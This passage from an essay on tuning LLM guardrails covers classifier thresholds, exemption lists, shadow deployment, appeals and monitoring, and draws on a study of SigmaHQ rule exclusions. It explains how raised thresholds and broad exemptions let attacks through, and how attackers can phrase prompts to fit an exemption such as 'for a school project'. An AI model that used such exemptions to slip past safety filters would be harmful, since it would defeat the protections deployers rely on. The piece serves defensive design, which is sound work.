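To check the counting method, the first author labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' messages. The author could judge 58 of the revisions that the method had counted as narrowings, and 48 of those had been counted correctly, a precision of 83%. At that precision the ratio would be about 4.5 to 1 even if every reversal were real. The maintainers' messages also support the interpretation, since words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of the messages for narrowings and 3.0% of those for revisions that changed neither way.

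The estimated recall of 91% is much less certain. It assumes that the method missed no narrowings among the 5,861 revisions with no apparent change to their exclusions, but the author could judge only 13 of these. Finding none in 13 is compatible with a true rate of about 20%, which would mean roughly 1,200 missed narrowings and a recall near 50%. Only one person rated the 120 cases, and they couldn't decide 27 of them and discussed 15 with an AI assistant.

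Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering a type of attack as on rules with backups. Dhananjeyan and U conclude that the process doesn't consider the consequences of an exclusion. But the comparison includes only 71 exclusions on sole rules, eight of which had been removed, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because a rule gets reviewed when it raises an alert, and an exclusion silences those alerts. This fits the data, but they didn't test it.

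Several parts of the study don't carry over to language-model rails. A Sigma rule is plain text, so anyone can read what it ignores. A deployer can lower a classifier's threshold as easily as raise it, so thresholds needn't accumulate changes the way lists of exclusions do. SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, whereas a deployer tunes one product. A detection rule alerts an analyst, while a rail usually blocks a user, who can complain. The closest match is a rail's list of exempted words, topics or users. Somebody adds an entry when customers complain, and often nobody is responsible for removing it. It isn't known whether those lists grow in the same way, but researchers could start to find out from NeMo Guardrails configurations on GitHub.

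### When loosening is right

A vendor that sets one default for thousands of deployers can't know how often each one is attacked or how much harm a false block does. If the pharmacy's bot can only answer questions and its customers keep getting blocked, the cost rule will probably give a higher threshold. Keeping the default is also a decision, and it would leave more of those customers wrongly blocked.

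Deployers may see the complaints caused by false alarms but not the attacks their classifier misses. Suppose a classifier blocks 9,990 harmless requests a month and one in 200 leads to a complaint, for a total of about 50. The deployer raises the threshold, and nearly all the complaints stop. If the change also lets through 200 more attacks and nobody notices them, it will look like a complete success, and the deployer will have good reason to raise the threshold again.

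tianpan.co describes the opposite problem. In its account, blocked users rarely complain and simply leave, while teams watch closely for harmful answers that get through. Both accounts could be true of different products, since employees who depend on a tool are more likely to complain than anonymous visitors to a website. Neither has been tested. A deployer can avoid relying on either by running a fixed set of labelled attacks and harmless prompts before and after each change.

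Raising a classifier's threshold lets through some attacks of every type, whereas an exemption lets through every attack that fits it. Attackers who learn about an exemption can make their attacks fit. Of the file-path exclusions in SigmaHQ, 64.1% would apply to any unprivileged program that used the right file name. An input rail that exempted any prompt containing "for a school project" would have the same weakness.

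### Keeping the choice visible

Shadow deployment lets a deployer see a guardrail's mistakes before customers do. Bedrock's detect mode and Azure's log-only settings both allow this. tianpan.co also recommends it for updates, with the new version running beside the old one and reviewers checking the requests on which they disagree. If the two versions agreed on 99.9% of a million requests, reviewers would have 1,000 to check. Comparing versions also catches vendor changes, which can shift a guardrail's error rates while the deployer's threshold stays the same.

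Once a guardrail is enforcing its decisions, someone has to read and label a sample of what it blocks, because the flag rate doesn't show which blocks were mistaken. Separate samples for each category and each part of the product are more useful than one overall sample. On Azure, deployers may also need diagnostic logs, which sometimes record a reason for a block that the ordinary response leaves out, according to a reply on Microsoft Q&A.

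Setting a separate threshold for each use reduces the need for broad exemptions. Azure lets a customer attach a different filter to each deployment, and AWS's detect-only interface lets a developer run different checks at different steps of an agent's task. The pharmacy could set a loose medical filter on its answers and keep a strict injection check on anything that reaches its ordering system.

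Appeal routes mostly serve developers. Azure's test page has a button for reporting filter mistakes to Microsoft. For the blocked clinical transcripts, the reply on Microsoft Q&A recommends a support ticket with a risk assessment and examples of the phrases that clinicians need. The pharmacy's customers can use neither route. A "this was a mistake" link beside each blocked answer would let them appeal and give the pharmacy disputed blocks to label. Attackers would click it too, so a person should review the reports before anyone changes the filter.

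Dhananjeyan and U recommend giving each exclusion in a detection rule an expiry or review date, and checking its breadth when a maintainer first proposes it. Both practices would work for guardrail exemptions. A deployer can also keep scoring exempted requests without blocking them, and use the log to see whether attackers have started to use the exemption, since an ordinary exclusion removes that evidence.

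Monitoring can also detect missing guardrails. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) raises an alert when one user repeatedly calls a Bedrock model without a guardrail in a short time. Elastic warns that people testing new deployments will also trigger it.
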